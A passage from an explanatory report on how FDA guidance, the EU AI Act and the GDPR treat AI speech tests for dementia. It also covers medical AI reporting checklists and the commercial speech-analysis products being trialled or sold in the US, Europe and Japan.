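One of the FDA's examples, a program that diagnoses bronchitis or a sinus infection from the sound waves produced when people cough or recite certain sentences, is close to a speech test for dementia. The FDA considers this program a device because it analyses a signal, doesn't use medical information as the second criterion defines it, and gives a specific diagnosis. A program that diagnoses Alzheimer's disease from a recording would presumably fail for the same reasons, and would still be a device however well its output was explained, because it has to meet all four criteria to avoid being one.

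The guidance has no example of a program that receives only a transcript, so the right-hand column of the next table is an inference from the FDA's general explanations.

| Criterion | Program that analyses a recording | Program that labels a typed transcript |
|---|---|---|
| 1. No image, signal or pattern | Fails | Probably passes |
| 2. Medical information | Fails | Uncertain |
| 3. Supports a professional's decision | Fails if it gives a specific diagnosis | Fails if it gives a specific diagnosis, may pass if it lists options |
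| 4. Reviewable basis | Makes no difference | Depends on what the maker discloses |

It is uncertain whether the program meets the second criterion because the FDA expects the information to be of the kind that professionals exchange when they discuss a patient, with its relevance to care supported by well-understood and accepted sources. A doctor might well tell a colleague that a patient couldn't name the stool, but would be less likely to mention the number of `[//]` codes in the transcript. If the program also makes the transcript from a recording, the FDA might decide that it processes a signal after all.

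The third criterion changed most in 2026. According to the National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026), the FDA will ease enforcement for software that recommends a single diagnosis or treatment when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. The FDA's example for a diagnosis is a program that names one disease "when alternative diagnoses are highly improbable".

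That hardly describes a patient at a memory clinic. A classifier that can only output "Alzheimer's disease" or "control" also doesn't account for other diagnoses. The FDA accepts lists of follow-up options, so a program that listed possible next steps, such as a blood test, a hearing test or a referral, would have a better chance of acceptance.

For the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends that makers tell doctors four things:

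- what the software is for, and for which users and patients;
- which inputs it needs and why they are relevant;
- how the maker developed and validated the algorithm, with enough detail for doctors to judge whether the data resemble their own patients;
- relevant facts about the individual patient, including missing or unexpected inputs.

The agency's example of failure is a program that suggests follow-up options after a mammogram. Its maker trained it on 100,000 cases from 10 clinical sites and clearly describes its purpose and users. It still fails because doctors can't see which parts of the medical record it considers, can't tell whether training and validation data were independent, and aren't told "the key variables that influenced the recommendations".

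Highlighted words that nobody has tested can't establish which key variables influenced the classifier's output, because "influenced" is a causal term. The FDA suggests usability testing in some cases, but it doesn't set a test of whether the displayed variables influenced the output. An explanation could therefore satisfy the wording of the guidance and still mislead the doctor.

The guidance also somewhat overstates what review achieves. The FDA treats letting clinicians review the basis for a suggestion as protection against automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated suggestions. But in the X-ray experiment, the biased model's advice made clinicians less accurate even when heatmaps showed its mistake.

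A program that fails the test can still be sold, but it is a device, and its maker may need clearance or approval first. Doctors don't necessarily learn more about the program from that process. A *JAMA* study described in AuntMinnie's *Data transparency is lacking for FDA-cleared Alzheimer's AI technology* found that the FDA authorised 24 AI devices for Alzheimer's disease and related dementias between 2015 and 2024. Of these, 22 came through the 510(k) route, in which a maker shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The researchers were concerned about how little information was available on the data behind the devices.

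### European rules on explanations

Most of the duties in the EU's AI Act apply to "high-risk" systems. As adopted in 2024, the Act counts a medical device that contains AI as high-risk if an independent body has to assess it before sale. EU device law generally requires such an assessment for software that informs diagnostic decisions, so a dementia classifier for clinics would normally be high-risk.

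Under Article 13, the provider must design a high-risk system so that the clinic using it can interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must cover the system's purpose, accuracy and known limits, including its performance for particular groups where appropriate. They must also describe any features that help explain the output, but only "where applicable". Under Article 14, the people overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or override the output.

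Neither article requires highlighted words. A provider could probably help a doctor interpret the classifier's output more by reporting that it has a specificity of 60% in people with depression than by highlighting words in the transcript.

Under Article 86 of the AI Act (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 86*), a person affected by a decision can ask the organisation that used the system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and she must consider that it harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights.

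The right in Article 86 covers only systems listed in Annex III of the Act. Medical devices usually become high-risk through the product laws in Annex I instead. A patient disputing a diagnosis therefore cannot invoke Article 86 if the classifier is high-risk only because it is a medical device.

The same classifier could come under Article 86 if it were used for a different purpose. Annex III includes systems for pricing life and health insurance, deciding eligibility for essential public benefits, and emergency triage. If a public authority refused someone benefits using a model like the one trained on German applications for long-term care, that person could probably demand an explanation, but a patient whose doctor relied on a similar model for a diagnosis could not, at least under this article.

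An amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Articles 13 and 14 now apply from 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. Article 86 had an original start date of 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*. The postponement may not cover it, because it is in the chapter on monitoring and remedies, not the one on high-risk systems.

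Patients may also be able to seek an explanation under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which lets people subject to certain fully automated decisions ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". A legal opinion from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, argues that Article 86 applies only where the GDPR gives no right to an explanation.

The Court of Justice interpreted the right under the GDPR in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The Court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach the result from her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. If the credit company claimed that some of the information was a trade secret,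 it had to give that information to the authority or court, which would weigh the interests on both sides.

The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. For a transcript, this means changing words and rerunning the classifier. A patient learns more about the classifier from "Replacing 'thing' with 'stool' lowers the probability from 0.90 to 0.88" than from seeing "thing" highlighted in red, and anyone with access to the classifier can check the statement. But because speech has many redundant cues, a patient could receive 100 accurate statements that changing one word makes no difference and still not know why she got the label.

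The GDPR right to an explanation also depends on how heavily a clinic relies on the classifier. In its 2023 *SCHUFA* judgment, the EU Court of Justice held that a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. By analogy, a clinic might owe its patients an explanation of the classifier's label if it nearly always adopts that label, but probably not if its doctors weigh the label against other tests.

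### What the reporting standards ask for

Researchers have also agreed on checklists for reporting medical AI studies. Three of them matter for transcripts.

TRIPOD-LLM (2025) covers studies that develop or evaluate large language models for health care. It recommends reporting, among other things, the model version, what data went into it, how researchers prompted it, and how they turned its text into results and judged them. STARD-AI (2025) covers studies of diagnostic accuracy. It recommends describing the participants, the data, the AI test and the reference diagnosis, and addressing bias and fairness. DECIDE-AI (2022) covers clinicians' first, small-scale use of a system. It recommends describing how the output looked to users, when users disagreed with it, and which errors occurred.

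Following these checklists would expose several of the problems in the Alzheimer's studies. For example, fully describing the participants and the test would reveal the imbalance of tasks in the Pitt corpus. DECIDE-AI's questions about disagreement also resemble the dermatology study's two measures of reliance.

A study can comply with all three reporting checklists and still describe a classifier that is no better than chance, or an explanation that nobody has tested. The checklists also leave researchers to decide what counts as a faithful explanation.

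Studies often do not test models on independent groups of people or evaluate explanations with their intended users. Menezes, Barbosa and Rodrigues (2026), in *From Single-Modal to Multi-Modal Artificial Intelligence in Alzheimer’s Disease*, reviewed 278 studies of AI for detecting or predicting the disease from brain scans and many other kinds of data. Only about 4% (about 11 studies) tested their models on a truly independent group of people. None of the 30 voice and speech studies that Ebraheem and colleagues reviewed explicitly evaluated its explanations with the people who would use them.

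Better data may help make classifiers more accurate, but testing their explanations would still take separate experiments. SpeechDx, a three-year international study, records people repeatedly and links their speech to diagnoses confirmed by biomarkers. The Alzheimer's Drug Discovery Foundation's *New Alzheimer's & Dementia Paper Highlights SpeechDx's Role in Advancing AI-Driven Tools* (2026) presents the study as an answer to the lack of large datasets of this kind. Researchers could use the data to test a classifier against the biological definition of Alzheimer's disease.

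### Speech tests in use in 2026

Companies already sell speech tests for cognitive decline, mostly for purposes short of diagnosis. None of these tests seems to be authorised to diagnose Alzheimer's disease from speech alone.

In the United States, Canary Speech (2026) lists a production version of its cognitive health model in a public registry of medical AI. A clinician records at least 40 seconds of conversation with a patient aged 50 or over, and the software returns results for mild cognitive impairment and Alzheimer's disease within about 15 seconds. The company describes it as decision support and leaves the diagnosis to clinicians. The entry's "regulatory status" section lists no FDA clearance, only certifications for privacy, security and AI management, which don't show whether the test is accurate. The instructions don't mention any explanation of how a patient's speech led to the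 results.

Product news can overstate a test's regulatory status. Speech Technology Magazine ran the headline *Aural Analytics Gets FDA Approval*, but the article reports that the FDA has registered the company's Speech Vitals as a "computerized cognitive assessment aid". Registration puts a product on the agency's list and doesn't mean the agency has approved it.

The clearest use in Europe is in drug trials. Mili, an automated phone agent from the German company ki:elements, calls people and gives them a ten-minute test. Several Alzheimer's trials use the score to choose whom to invite for more expensive examinations. In a study of 736 people from five groups in Spain, the UK, Germany and Sweden, the score detected abnormal amyloid with an AUROC of up to 0.74.

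An AUROC of 0.74 can be useful for choosing which trial candidates to scan. If the scores of people with and without abnormal amyloid follow bell curves of equal width, some cut-off gives a sensitivity and specificity of about 68% each. Suppose 40% of 1,000 candidates have abnormal amyloid. The test would select 272 of those 400 and 192 of the other 600, so 59% of the people selected would have it. To find 100 participants with abnormal amyloid, the trial would need about 170 scans instead of the 250 needed without the test, but it would have to phone about 370 people.

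A false positive here leads to a needless scan, which corrects the error, while a false negative means a missed place in a trial. The same 59% would be a very poor basis for telling someone she has Alzheimer's disease. The company's announcement mentions 70 speech features behind the score but doesn't describe any explanation of an individual caller's score.

Stefanie Köhler presented her findings on Mili, a phone test, at a German geriatrics congress in September 2026. Healthcare in Europe's *Phonebots listen out for Alzheimer’s* (2026) reports that she found it usable but stressed the need for consent, privacy, fairness and human support.

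The product most like the classifiers in the Alzheimer's studies is Japan's SDS-881, from FRONTEO and the drug company Shionogi. It analyses a free conversation of ten minutes or more between a patient and a health professional to detect possible cognitive decline and so support a doctor's diagnosis. Speech-recognition software first turns the conversation into text, which the AI program then analyses (豊柴, 2025). FRONTEO (2025) announced the start of a clinical trial in June 2025 and said it was aiming for approval in the 2026 fiscal year.

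ExaMD, another Japanese company, is testing a device that needs only two 30-second samples of free conversation. According to Japan's clinical trial registry, jRCT (2026), the device sorts people into "healthy" or "mild cognitive impairment or dementia", and the trial measures its sensitivity, specificity and safety. ExaMD's parent company, ExaWizards (2026), hopes for approval by March 2027.

Japan's device regulator, the PMDA, is preparing rules for medical software used in cognitive and similar tests. Its June 2026 draft, *認知機能等の検査に使用するプログラム医療機器の審査ポイント*, sets out how makers should evaluate software for each of several intended purposes. This is sensible, since a test can be good enough for one purpose and useless for another.

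Both Japanese developers already offer related products outside medicine. From April 2026, an insurance company's customers could use a web application by Shionogi and FRONTEO that scores the "health" of their thinking from a conversation. Shionogi's *AI解析による会話型「あたまの健康度」判定Webアプリケーション「トークラボ KIBIT」を朝日生命「みんなのあんしん 100年プロジェクト」で提供開始* (2026) describes the score as a combined measure based on the conversation's coherence and variety of vocabulary, and states that it is not for diagnosing disease.

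ExaMD's CogniTalk scores about 30 seconds of speech on a ten-level scale. It builds on the technology in the device that is still being trialled, according to Mynavi News' *ExaMDが30秒の会話で認知機能の変化を可視化するAI「CogniTalk」開発、APIやエッジAIなど多様な形態で提供* (2026). The company suggests using it in care homes, at bank counters, in call centres, and in services related to insurance and driving licences.

Outside a clinic, such as at a bank, a low score could affect someone's money or licence even though nobody calls it a diagnosis. A doctor who doubts a score can ask about the patient's history or order a blood test, but a bank clerk can do neither and cannot tell whether the score reflects a memory problem, a cold or a noisy phone line.
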